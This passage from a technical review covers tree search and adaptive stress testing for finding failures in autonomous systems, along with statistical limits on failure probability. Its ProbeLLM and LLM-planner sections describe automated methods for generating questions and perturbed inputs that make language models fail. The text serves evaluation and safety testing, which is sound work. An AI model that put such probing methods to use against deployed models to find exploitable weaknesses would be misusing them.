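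On a detailed simulator with 25 steps per run, saving states cut the time for 440 runs by 45%, from 413 to 227 seconds. This is about the expected saving, since an average run skips 11 of the 25 steps, or 44%, if the starting point moves from step 0 to step 22 at an even pace. Lytskjold and Mengshoel estimate that networks and saved states together could double the efficiency of the search when runs are slow. Nearly all of this gain comes from the saved states, which make runs 1.8 times as fast, while the networks add a factor of 1.1. The estimate combines success rates from the simple simulator with running times from the detailed one.

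Saved states require a simulator that can store and restore them, but some simulators accept only seeds. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, compared seeds with direct control of other boats' speed and heading on the same ferry. In 50,000 runs of each, 4,035 of the black-box runs with seeds (8.1%) ended in failure, compared with 4,493 of the grey-box runs with direct control (9.0%). Seeds therefore found only slightly fewer failures in this test, though the crosswalk test suggests they are a larger handicap when the aim is to find likely failures.

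Vatle and colleagues don't name the learning algorithm behind either version, so their result isn't evidence for or against tree search. They include no random baseline, and collisions may not have been rare, because a failure only required the moving ferry to enter a safety zone that reached 22.5 to 32.5 metres from the other boat. Lytskjold and Mengshoel mention a different ship-avoidance system that failed from about 10% of random starting positions.

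### Control systems and the choice of inputs

A yearly competition compares programs that search for violations of formal requirements. Its 2020 report, *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020), gives results for two search programs by Zhang, Ernst and others. One is the tree search with hill climbing, and the other is adaptive Las Vegas tree search, which replaces the UCT formula with random choices. Each program had 50 trials per requirement and at most 300 simulations per trial. The table shows the number of successful trials for some of the harder requirements, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

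| Requirement | Tree search | Las Vegas | Deep RL | S-TaLiRo (optimiser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 50 (33) | 39 (126) | 50 (170) |
| Car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting | 50 (3) | 26 (125) | 50 (1) | 49 (18) |
| Magnet settles near its target | 50 (177) | 26 (177) | 50 (1) | 49 (68) |
| Five cars in a row, requirement 3 | 50 (14) | 4 (208) | 44 (14) | 50 (22) |
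| Five cars in a row, requirement 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 (120) | 0 |
| Five cars in a row, requirement 5 | 50 (132) | 39 (118) | 32 (37) | 50 (75) |

No method does best on every requirement. The inputs each program may try probably explain much of the pattern. The Las Vegas program tries extreme values first and uses at most four segments (three for the magnet). This suits the first requirement, because holding full throttle is a simple way to reach a high speed. Tree search could change its inputs every five seconds, so it had 20 segments for the cars in a row and more ways to violate those requirements. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, tree search broke a similar speed limit every time, but the car had 30 seconds instead of 20.

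Deep reinforcement learning also had the advantage of adjusting its inputs during a run in response to the system's outputs, so it often succeeded in its first simulation. Tree search learns from a run only after it ends.

These rankings are six years old, and Ernst and colleagues called for harder problems. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) document later competitions with other tools and entrants. The 2020 table is useful for comparing the two search programs with each other, but not for choosing the best tool today.

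Engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA used a simpler version of the method on an aircraft's pitch control (Delmas, Loquen and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Property Falsification on Hybrid Systems*). UCT chose from a short, fixed list of inputs, each lasting five seconds, so it didn't need progressive widening. The engineers ran it on the normal control law and on altered versions, then checked by hand whether the best runs exposed the expected defects.

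| Test | Inputs to choose from | Runs per decision | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight parameter overshoots its target | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| Sustained rapid oscillation | 12 | 120 | 10 |
| Autopilot disconnects in weak wind | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Autopilot disconnects in strong wind | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Delmas and colleagues call the results surprisingly good and report that the runs pinpointed unsafe behaviour in every test, but they had no baseline for comparison. In strong wind, UCT had just enough runs to try each input once, so the exploration bonus had almost no effect. The program was in effect trying every wind once with a random continuation and keeping the best. The results there must have depended mostly on the reward, and they list its design as one of the method's main limitations, along with the choice of inputs and their duration.

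### Changing the reward or the bonus alone

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, kept the tree search and changed only its reward. They tested a neural network that drives a car on a three-lane motorway. At each step, the search chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest vehicles, from 390,625 possible combinations. The baseline reward used the distance to the vehicle ahead. For the new reward, people labelled traffic situations as dangerous or safe, and a second network learned to predict their labels. When that network's predictions were less certain, the reward relied more on the distance.

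In one of two starting situations, human judgement led the same search to failures in which the car misbehaved more. The median share of time steps with an unsafe response by the car rose from 21% to 32%, according to a separate set of driving-safety rules. A reward based on the driving network's own estimates of its options increased the share only slightly. The study measured the quality of the failures, not how quickly the search found them. The printed formula for the baseline rewards a larger distance, which would lead the search away from collisions, so the program presumably used the opposite sign.

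In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) simulated traffic on Hong Kong streets and searched for collisions by controlling one vehicle. Their program subtracts the exploration bonus instead of adding it when the search is deep in the tree or after enough visits. This lower confidence bound favours options that have done well over many visits.

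Suppose a node has 1,000 visits and c = 100, with one option averaging −600 over 400 visits and another averaging −500 over four. The usual rule adds the exploration bonus, which gives scores of −587 and −369, so the second option is chosen. Subtracting the bonus gives −613 and −631, so the first is chosen. Subtracting makes sense for choosing a reliable result at the end, but it could be harmful during a search for a rare failure, because the search then avoids the branches it has sampled least.

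Subtracting the bonus made the collisions smoother. The average penalty fell from 107 to 52 for harsh acceleration and from 88 to 51 for emergency braking. Li and colleagues report collisions in 85% of their searches but give no separate rate for the version that always adds the bonus, so we can't tell whether the change makes collisions easier or harder to find. Their baseline for collisions was a vehicle that drives normally, which never crashed. A vehicle making random manoeuvres would have been a fairer baseline.

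This and Zhang and colleagues' tests of c provide nearly all the direct evidence on the bonus. In those tests, an almost greedy search did badly, and larger values of c gave nearly the same results as each other. No comparison in this section changes only the speed of widening.

### Conditions that favour tree search

Tree search needs a miss distance that distinguishes good beginnings from bad ones, and a tester can check for this before a long search. The tester picks 100 random seeds for the first second and runs each with ten random continuations. If miss distances have a standard deviation of 1,000 feet and the first second doesn't matter, the 100 averages will have a standard deviation of about 316 feet, because averaging ten runs reduces the spread by a factor of √10. A clearly larger spread means the first second affects the distance, and tree search can learn from that. The same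 check works for a first decision that lasts five or ten seconds. It can't show whether short distances lead to failures, and it doesn't help with failures that come without warning.

For tree search to work well, early decisions also have to affect the outcome, because the tree rarely reaches the late ones. Tree search did well with 12 waypoints and with driving inputs that change every five seconds, but badly at the crosswalk with 100 short steps. A neural network can apply what it learns at one step to all the others, while a tree has to learn about each branch separately. When a test has many similar steps, a tester should therefore make each decision last longer or use deep reinforcement learning, provided a useful distance measure is available.

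Finally, tree search must be able to return to an earlier situation exactly and quickly. Random simulation, the cross-entropy method and ordinary reinforcement learning don't need this, since they can start every run afresh. They are also easier to spread over many computers. A hundred machines can do random runs without sharing results, whereas tree search works best if each run can use the results of all the earlier ones. Comparing methods by number of runs ignores how easily those runs can be done in parallel.

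Random simulation is often good enough if the tester only wants to see one failure. The flight-plan predictor failed about once in 1,000 random runs, so 3,000 runs would find at least one failure with about 95% probability. In that case, tree search is worth the extra effort mainly for finding more likely failures. When failures are much rarer, it is worth the effort for finding any failure at all.

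## How can the search find different failures and not the same one again?

A tester who has found one failure usually wants to find other kinds, because each kind may need its own repair. But with the stress-testing reward, only a more likely failure improves the score after the first is found. Suppose the most likely failure of one kind has a log-likelihood of −40 and the most likely failure of another kind has −45. Once the search has found the first, finding the second doesn't improve the score. Even a perfect search would return a single failure, which Lipkis and Agogino describe as the mode, or most probable point, of the distribution of failures.

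The tree strengthens this effect. A failing run often still fails after a small change, so branches near a known failure have high averages, while searching elsewhere takes many harmless runs. For example, most runs in the flight-plan search repeated failures it had already found.

### Rewarding distance from earlier failures

A tester can penalise a known failure, as Lee and colleagues did for pilots who accelerated hard against an instruction, but each kind of failure needs a new rule.

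In *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) instead added domain information to the reward. In a crosswalk scenario, tree search found more varied failures with this reward than with the plain one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes two such additions in detail.

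The first counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke a set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. Corso and colleagues tested it with deep reinforcement learning, and in most of the collisions they found, the car broke the rules over a quarter of the time. This definition excludes collisions that no car could avoid, but it does not steer the search toward a second kind of failure.

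The second addition rewards dissimilarity. The program cuts the paths of two failing runs into n pieces each and finds the centre of each piece. The distance between the runs is

D = (1/n) · Σ ‖cᵢ − c′ᵢ‖,

where cᵢ and c′ᵢ are the centres of the i-th pieces. A new failure earns a constant times its average distance from the failures on a list of the best so far. Corso and colleagues tried this with tree search on two cars and two pedestrians, and each search returned its 25 highest-scoring failures.

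| Kind of failure | Plain reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In the failures found with the plain reward, the car had typically stopped well before the crosswalk when a pedestrian moved up to the car, so engineers had nothing to repair. The dissimilarity reward exposed two weaknesses in the cars. But the list included only the 25 highest-scoring failures, so the plain search may also have found other kinds and ranked them too low to list.

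Averaging the distances can also give a repeated failure a higher score than a new one. Suppose the list holds 24 failures of kind A and one of kind B, whose path lies 10 metres from theirs. Another copy of B would score 9.6, its average distance in metres from the failures on the list, while a new kind that lies 5 metres from both would score only 5. Using the distance to the nearest known failure would fix this, since the copy of B would then score zero.

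Searches without trees also benefit from rewarding variety. *The Pursuit of Diversity* compares a program that maximises only the likelihood of failure with one that also maximises the variety of tests. The second found up to 83% more unique failures in a self-driving car and up to 40% more in a parking program. Rewarding variety alone could lead to absurd scenarios, so *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines it with a preference for realistic ones. It reports finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling.

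### Good-UCB

Another approach, from work on power grid security, changes the bandit rule instead of the failures' scores. Grid operators have perhaps half an hour to find out which of more than 100,000 possible disruptions could bring down the grid, too little time to simulate them all. An earlier program drew disruptions from a probability distribution that favoured dangerous ones, but it favoured only a few of them, so after a few draws the program mostly drew the same ones again. Engineers could build several such distributions from different assumptions, but they would then have to decide which one to draw from next.

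*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) treats each distribution as an arm whose reward is the discovery of something new. It estimates the chance of a discovery with the Good–Turing method. If one draw in a sample of n shows a dangerous disruption that appears in no other draw, it would have been a discovery after the other n − 1. The share of such draws in the sample therefore estimates the chance that the next draw is a discovery.

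Good-UCB adds a confidence bonus to this estimate. At draw t, it picks the source i with the highest value of

Uᵢ / nᵢ + C √(ln(4t) / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of draws from source i, and Uᵢ is the number of dangerous items that it has produced exactly once and no other source has produced at all.

In the following example, a tester has made 220 runs from three starting positions and has sorted the failures into kinds. C is 0.1.

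| Source | Runs | Failures | Kinds seen exactly once | Failure rate | Estimated chance of a new kind | Good-UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0.026 |
| B | 100 | 6 | 4 | 6% | 4% | 0.066 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.108 |

A search for the highest failure rate would stay with A. Good-UCB runs C next, and if C produces no more failures, it switches to B after about 20 runs.

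Bubeck and colleagues proved that Good-UCB is optimal in the limit of very many items, under three assumptions. The sources have no dangerous items in common, each source has the same number of items N, and each source draws its items with equal probability. Suppose a share qᵢ of source i's items is dangerous, and the goal is to reduce the undiscovered share to λ in every source. After n draws from a source, about e^(−n/N) of its dangerous items are still undiscovered, so getting from qᵢ to λ takes N · ln(qᵢ/λ) draws. The best possible total is therefore

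N · Σ ln(qᵢ/λ), summed over the sources where qᵢ is above λ,

and Good-UCB needs no more than this in the limit. Sampling K sources evenly takes K · N · ln(q₁/λ), where q₁ is the largest share. One of the paper's simulations has seven sources with shares of 51.2%, 25.6%, 12.8% and so on down to 0.8%. Reducing every share to 6.4% takes 4.2N draws with Good-UCB and 14.6N with even sampling. If all sources are equally rich, Good-UCB has no advantage.

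The guarantee for a finite number of draws is much weaker. With seven sources and 10,000 draws, it allows Good-UCB to find about 19,000 fewer items than an ideal strategy, which is more than the number of draws. Bubeck and colleagues explain that the bound doesn't account for the fact that a dangerous item the search missed can still be found later, whereas the reward lost on a bad choice in an ordinary bandit problem can't be recovered. In simulations, Good-UCB clearly beat sampling the sources evenly, with as few as 128 items per source and in a test that violated all three assumptions. In that test, it did better with C = 0.02 than with C = 0.1 because interesting items were rare. The proof of the finite guarantee uses C ≈ 4.2.

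Good-UCB requires a rule for when two failures count as the same. With continuous disturbances, no run repeats exactly, so without one every failure counts as seen once. The estimated chance of finding a new failure then equals the failure rate, and the search would go back to source A.

### What counts as a distinct failure

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count only failures that weren't already on record, because some programs start their search from recorded failures and can return the same ones. They then group the failures by how the runs unfolded, because a new failure can still be a slight variation of an old one. Their own program, which learns to predict how a test will go, found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best alternative on three control tasks. The number of groups is arbitrary. Almost any search covers both groups if there are only two, and trivial variations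 count as different if there are very many. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40, and their program covered the most groups in almost every case.

The failures a search finds can become more diverse by one measure and less diverse by another. The traffic search by Li and colleagues gives a bonus for distinct collisions. When they added penalties for unrealistic driving, the number of new collision paths per search rose from 381 to 428, and the share of searches that found a collision rose from 76% to 85%. But the search went from using all kinds of dangerous manoeuvres about equally to mostly braking hard. The comparison doesn't show what the bonus contributes, because only the penalties changed.

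For engineers, the most useful definition is often that two failures are the same if one repair prevents both. A tester can apply this definition only after the search, by repairing the system and replaying all the recorded failures. During the search, the program has to use a substitute, such as the distance between paths.

### ProbeLLM

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to find questions that language models answer wrongly. Each node contains a question, its correct answer and the tested model's answer. To extend a node, another language model, usually GPT-5.2, writes a new question and works out the answer using web search and a Python interpreter.

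The search has two levels. At the first, it chooses between a broad and a local mode, each with its own tree. In the broad mode, the program groups the earlier questions by topic, shows the question writer one example from each group, and asks for something different. In the local mode, it asks for a variation of an existing question, for example with other names or numbers. At the second level, it walks down the chosen tree to the question it will extend. At both levels it picks the option with the highest value of

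E/N + β √(ln N_parent / N),

where N is the number of questions generated below the option and E is how many of them the model got wrong. A fixed limit on the number of children takes the place of progressive widening.

Huang and colleagues started with questions from five standard benchmarks and tested 12 models on 100 new questions for each benchmark. The models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. The program grouped the wrong answers by the question and a description of the mistake to identify kinds of error. The next table compares these groups with those from the benchmarks' own questions. Its error counts come from the average group sizes and exclude errors that fit no group.

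| Model | Benchmarks: errors | Benchmarks: groups | ProbeLLM: errors | ProbeLLM: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 121 | 4 | 108 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 241 | 4 | 239 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 228 | 2 | 149 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 150 | 6 | 191 | 18 |

ProbeLLM found several times as many groups from similar numbers of errors, so collecting more errors doesn't fully explain the difference. The exact number of groups is less informative. When Huang and colleagues varied the settings of the grouping method, pairs of errors that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, they report 5 groups in one experiment and 10 in two others in which different models wrote the questions.

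The main baseline was AutoDetect, which uses a language model to identify the target model's weak topics and then writes harder questions about them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's questions led to errors, compared with 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's. A second baseline, PAIR, reached 35% to 46%, but it was designed for another purpose and serves only as a reference point. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the UCB rule, because ProbeLLM's question writer also had tools. Comparing ProbeLLM with a version that picks the mode and the question at random would show how much the rule adds.

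The rule doesn't reward variety. Suppose the local mode has produced 24 wrong answers to 30 questions, all variations of one mistake. The broad mode has produced 4 wrong answers to 10 questions, all different. The error rates are 80% and 40%, and with β = 1 the search continues in the local mode. If only the first five errors of each kind counted, the rates would be 17% and 40%, and the search would switch to the broad mode. Huang and colleagues suggest such a capped count to express the goal of finding different failures, but they consider it hard to optimise directly, and their program groups the errors only after the search.

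### False failures attract the search

A search that favors topics with high failure rates also favors topics where correct answers are often marked wrong. Suppose a language model answers questions on 20 topics and gets 2% wrong on each. The judge, the program that marks the answers, rejects half of the correct answers on one topic. If a tester spreads 1,000 questions evenly over the topics, the judge flags about 20 real errors and 25 correct answers. If a search instead gives 800 of the 1,000 questions to the topic with the highest reported failure rate, the judge still flags about 20 real errors, but also about 390 correct answers.

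In ProbeLLM, human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge in every case they checked, but they found that about 6% of the reference answers were wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. If GPT-5.2's questions had the same share of wrong reference answers, these could account for up to a fifth of its 29% average error rate. For a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, false failures at the 6% rate would outnumber real ones about 60 to 1.

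Outdated records cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues reran failures recorded during a parking program's training, and more than half no longer occurred with the final version. A tester can avoid much of this by checking each failure with a second method before adding it to the tree. When failures are rare, few runs need the check, so it adds little work.

### Language models as planners

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied adaptive stress testing to language models that drive a simulated car. The program freezes the traffic at one moment and changes the description the model receives. The program can request a cautious or aggressive driving style, leave out positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes, remove worked examples, add sensor noise, or shuffle the order of the details.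 These changes allow 240 descriptions.

For each description, the program asks the model five times what to do and scores how undesirable the answers are. One score is the entropy of the five answers, which is high when they disagree. Another is the negative of the driving reward, which is high when the chosen actions lead to crashes. The reward for each change to the description is the resulting rise or fall in the score. Along a path, these rewards add up to the score of the final description, so the order of the changes doesn't affect the total. Unlike the usual stress-testing reward, this one has no term for likelihood, so the loss of all speed data isn't penalized for being much rarer than other faults.

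Chakraborty and colleagues used tree search with progressive widening on 20 traffic situations for each of three small models. The full search made 1,000 passes. Two shorter searches made 100 and 64 passes and covered about 60 of the 240 descriptions. The table shows how many of the descriptions the searches tried led to three or more different answers when the search maximised entropy.

| Model | Full search | 100 passes, up to 5 changes | 64 passes, up to 7 changes |
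|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.0 8B | 24% | 27% | 18% |

The shorter searches find about the same share of disagreement as the full one. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the shorter searches are efficient because their results are similar to those of the full search, but a search that steers towards disagreement should find a higher share of it than one that covers nearly everything. On this measure, 60 descriptions picked at random would probably have done as well. With only 240 descriptions, a tester can also try them all, which takes 1,200 answers per situation. Tree search would be more useful with many more possible changes.

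The program stores the five answers and reuses them whenever it returns to a description. This saves money and makes results repeatable, but it also preserves results that arose by chance. If, on every description, a model chose one action 90% of the time and two others 5% of the time each, all three would appear among five answers about 4% of the time, so about ten of the 240 descriptions would look unstable by chance. Asking the model again about the highest-scoring descriptions would expose most of these.

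These tests examine a single decision, but in longer tasks the point where the search branches off also matters. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tests language models in conversations with simulated users. Repeating whole conversations soon stopped exposing failures in new tasks, but going back to a point in an existing conversation and trying a different reply kept exposing them.

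### An upper bound for the search and a lower bound for the final choice

When results are random, the tester also has to decide which failures to report. Suppose one manoeuvre has caused a collision in 3 of 3 runs and another in 80 of 100. With c = 0.5, the UCB exploration bonus is 0.62 for the first and 0.11 for the second.

| Manoeuvre | Observed rate | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
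| 3 collisions in 3 runs | 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 80 collisions in 100 runs | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Choosing the first manoeuvre for its upper bound is sensible as long as the search continues. If the manoeuvre's true rate is low, a few more runs will reveal that. But if the search stops trying a good manoeuvre, it never collects the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

Once the search ends, no further runs will correct an overestimate. If 50 manoeuvres each cause a collision 40% of the time, about three of them will do so in all of their first three runs. Picking the highest observed rate would then select one of these three, even though its true rate is only 40%. The lower bound favours the second manoeuvre, which has a long record of collisions.

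Li and colleagues also use the lower bound during the search, so at deep nodes an option with few visits can drop out permanently. Its lower bound doesn't rise without new runs, and it falls slowly as the search visits other options. The search therefore tends to repeat what worked before, which makes it harder to find different failures.

In a deterministic simulator, the tester can report a failure after a single run without calculating any bound.

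## What does it show if the search finds nothing?

In the ACAS X tests, the search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues write that in such cases, either no sequence of pilot commands leads from the starting position to a collision, or one does and the search missed it. Some of their shorter searches probably did miss one, because searches with more computing time found collisions in more encounters.

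Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but it needs a mathematical model of the whole system and is hard to apply to large ones. Corso and colleagues write that, with a simulator, confidence in a system's safety grows with further sampling if no failures turn up. For independent random runs, a simple formula gives how much it grows, but that formula doesn't apply to tree search.

### The 3/n rule for random runs

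Suppose every random run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all end harmlessly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this outcome a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n harmless runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients, and warns that seeing no side effects in a trial doesn't show that a drug has none.

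For n = 2,000 the limit is 0.15%, or one in 667. That is too high to tell us much about a system as safe as ACAS X, which averages one near-collision in 5,700 encounters. At that rate, 2,000 random runs have a 71% chance of producing no near-collisions. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester needs three million harmless runs.

The limit also covers only the situations the runs sampled. If a tester makes 2,000 random runs from each of 100 starting positions and sees no failure, the average failure probability over those 100 positions is at most 3/200,000. But if 3% of all possible positions always led to a collision, a sample of 100 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Without further assumptions, the limit for the whole airspace is therefore about 3%. Drawing a new starting position for each run avoids this problem.

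### Why the rule fails for guided runs

The derivation multiplies the same factor, 1 − p, n times, which assumes that every run has the same chance p of failing. In tree search, earlier results determine which branches the next run enters, so the chance of failure changes from run to run, and the tester doesn't know what it is for any given run.

In the earlier example with two opening moves, A always ends in a near miss and B ends in a collision once in 1,000 runs. If pilots choose A and B equally often, the failure probability is one in 2,000. But UCT, with the exploration constant that the theory requires, has a 97% chance of finding no collision in 10,000 runs. The 3/n rule would then put the failure probability below one in 3,333, which is wrong. With 10,000 random runs, the chance of seeing no collision is only 0.7%.

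The rule can also understate the evidence for safety, because a guided search is more likely than random simulation to find a failure if short miss distances lead towards one. The tester can't tell from an unsuccessful search alone whether the rule overstates or understates the evidence.

For the same reason, the share of failing runs in a guided search isn't a failure probability. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) trained a program to choose disturbances for a version of ACAS X for small drones. 97% of the runs ended in failure, which measures how well the program causes failures. The 18% "find rate" that Lee and colleagues report isn't a failure probability either, because each search it counts consists of 2,000 runs.

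### Random runs inside and beside the search

The 3/n rule does apply to the random simulations that MCTS-SA runs whenever progressive widening adds a seed at the root. Only the number of visits determines when this happens, so earlier results don't influence these simulations. A search of 2,000 runs with the ACAS X settings includes about 320 of them. If none of the 320 fails, the failure probability from that starting position is at most 0.9%, with 95% confidence. The other 1,680 runs don't tighten this bound.

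A tester who wants a tighter limit on the failure rate can make a separate set of random runs. If 3,000 runs are all harmless, the limit is 0.1%. If the tester finds a failure and repairs the system, the count restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested a different system.

### Weighting runs by their probability

Importance weighting lets a tester sample dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in service and correct for this in the estimate. Each failure has the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the run x under the disturbance model and q(x) is the probability that the tester's program generates it. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

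Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre has a probability of one in 10,000, and one in ten of its continuations fails. The tester forces the manoeuvre in half of 1,000 runs and sees 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true failure probability.

Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on a runway example with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million weighted samples gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Random simulation would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure.

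If no run fails, however, the weighted estimate is zero, whatever the true probability. A tester can still get an upper limit of 3/(εn) on that probability by making a known share ε of the n runs entirely random. Lipkis and Agogino instead mix at every step, drawing each disturbance from the original model with probability ε and otherwise from a copy of the model shifted towards the learned failure. With ε = 0.5 and 50 steps, the weight of a run can reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A failure that the sample missed could have a weight that large, so a sample without failures gives no useful limit.

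*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines searching for failures with estimating their probability. The method repeatedly fits a statistical model that predicts where failures lie, and uses it to choose further tests. When no test has failed, the estimated failure probability depends heavily on what the model assumes about untested inputs.

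#### Why UCB choices have no useful weights

At a node that has reached its widening cap, the UCT rule picks one seed with probability 1 and all others with probability 0. A failure that begins with another seed can't occur in that run, and calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero.

A program could randomise the choice of seed, for example by drawing a new seed 10% of the time and otherwise using the one with the highest UCT score. The weights would then be valid even though the top-scoring seed changes, because the program can calculate the probabilities at each choice. But the top-scoring seed is only one of 4.3 billion equally likely seeds, and the program uses it 90% of the time, so choosing it even once multiplies a run's weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nearly all the weight would go to runs made entirely of new seeds, which are ordinary random simulations. To gain anything from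 weighting, the tester has to control the disturbances directly and make whole ranges of them more likely, instead of repeating single values.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they search more thoroughly near where they have already found a rare species. They correct for it with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by its chance of entering the sample. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme calls for similar corrections in search-based software testing.

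### Importance splitting

Importance splitting keeps the original disturbance model and copies runs that come close to failure. A tester could apply it to an aircraft encounter, for example.

1. The program makes 1,000 random runs. In 100 of them, the aircraft come within 3,000 feet of each other.
2. It returns to the moments when they did so and starts 1,000 new runs from these 100 situations, with fresh random disturbances. In 100 of the new runs, the aircraft come within 1,500 feet.
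3. It repeats this for 1,000 feet, and again 100 runs succeed.
4. It starts a last 1,000 runs from there and counts the collisions.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the four shares. If five of the runs in the last step end in a collision, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005, or five in a million. If none does, applying the 3/n rule to the last step gives an upper limit of roughly 0.001 × 0.003, or three in a million. With 4,000 ordinary random runs and no collisions, the upper limit would be 750 in a million.

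The splitting limit is approximate, because the first three shares are estimates and runs that start from the same situation aren't independent. It can be badly wrong if most collisions follow a sudden dive, because few of the 100 copied situations may then be dangerous, and the result depends on whether the sample included one.

Like tree search, splitting returns to promising situations, which it can do just by replaying seeds. But it continues from them by a fixed rule with random disturbances, so the tester knows what share of the original probability each run represents.

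### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have studied a similar question for fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug when none has done so yet. (This is Seongmin Lee, not the Ritchie Lee of the ACAS X tests.) They bound it in two steps:

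residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input causes anything new, such as running a piece of code that no earlier input reached. The coverage rate is the expected number of new pieces of code that the next input will reach.

The Good–Turing method estimates the coverage rate from the number of pieces of code that exactly one input has reached. The estimate can be far too high when one unusual input reaches many new pieces at once. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the 100th input raises the number of pieces reached by only one input from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises to 10.2, which is useless as a limit on a probability, since no probability exceeds 1. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

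On eight real programs, the new estimate had a median error one-fifth as large as Good–Turing's. But on four programs with known bugs, it overestimated the residual risk by an average factor of about 40 to 350, depending on the program.

For independent random inputs, the 3/n rule often gives a tighter limit on the chance of a bug than the estimated discovery probability does. In one trial on the font library FreeType, 59 groups of code had been reached only once after 24 hours of testing, so the estimated discovery probability was 59/n. If no input has triggered a bug, the 3/n rule gives a limit about 20 times lower and needs no data on code coverage. The discovery probability is more useful for judging whether further testing would reveal new behaviour.

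#### Adaptive bias

Many fuzzers store inputs that reach new code and generate later inputs by changing the stored ones. This makes certain bugs easier to find as testing continues, so early inputs are a poor guide to later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimates designed for random inputs substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relies on these estimates may stop too early, when reaching the acceptable risk would take a test orders of magnitude longer.

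Böhme's *STADS* (2018) explains that the bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer. But this bias can be hard to correct during a test of ordinary length. Lee and Böhme compared three corrected estimates in 24-hour tests of eight programs.

| Estimate | Typical error in discovery probability |
|---|---|
| Counts only code reached once since the fuzzer last stored an input | 2,600 times too low |
| Separate estimate for each stored input, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks it | 70 times too high |
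| The same, with once-reached code grouped by input | 33 times too high |

(The factors come from average errors on a logarithmic scale.)

The second and third methods could in principle work for a tree, with branches in place of stored inputs, but they need the probability of picking each branch, and under the UCT rule this is always 0 or 1. A tester would also need a suitable definition of new behaviour. A collision can run the same code as a safe pass with different numbers, so code coverage can stop growing while failures remain undiscovered. For ACAS X, the sequence of instructions to the pilots might be a better measure.

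Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give only the chance that the search finds a failure on its next run, which a tester can use to decide whether to continue. A regulator wants to know the chance of a failure in service, which depends on the disturbance model and not on the search.

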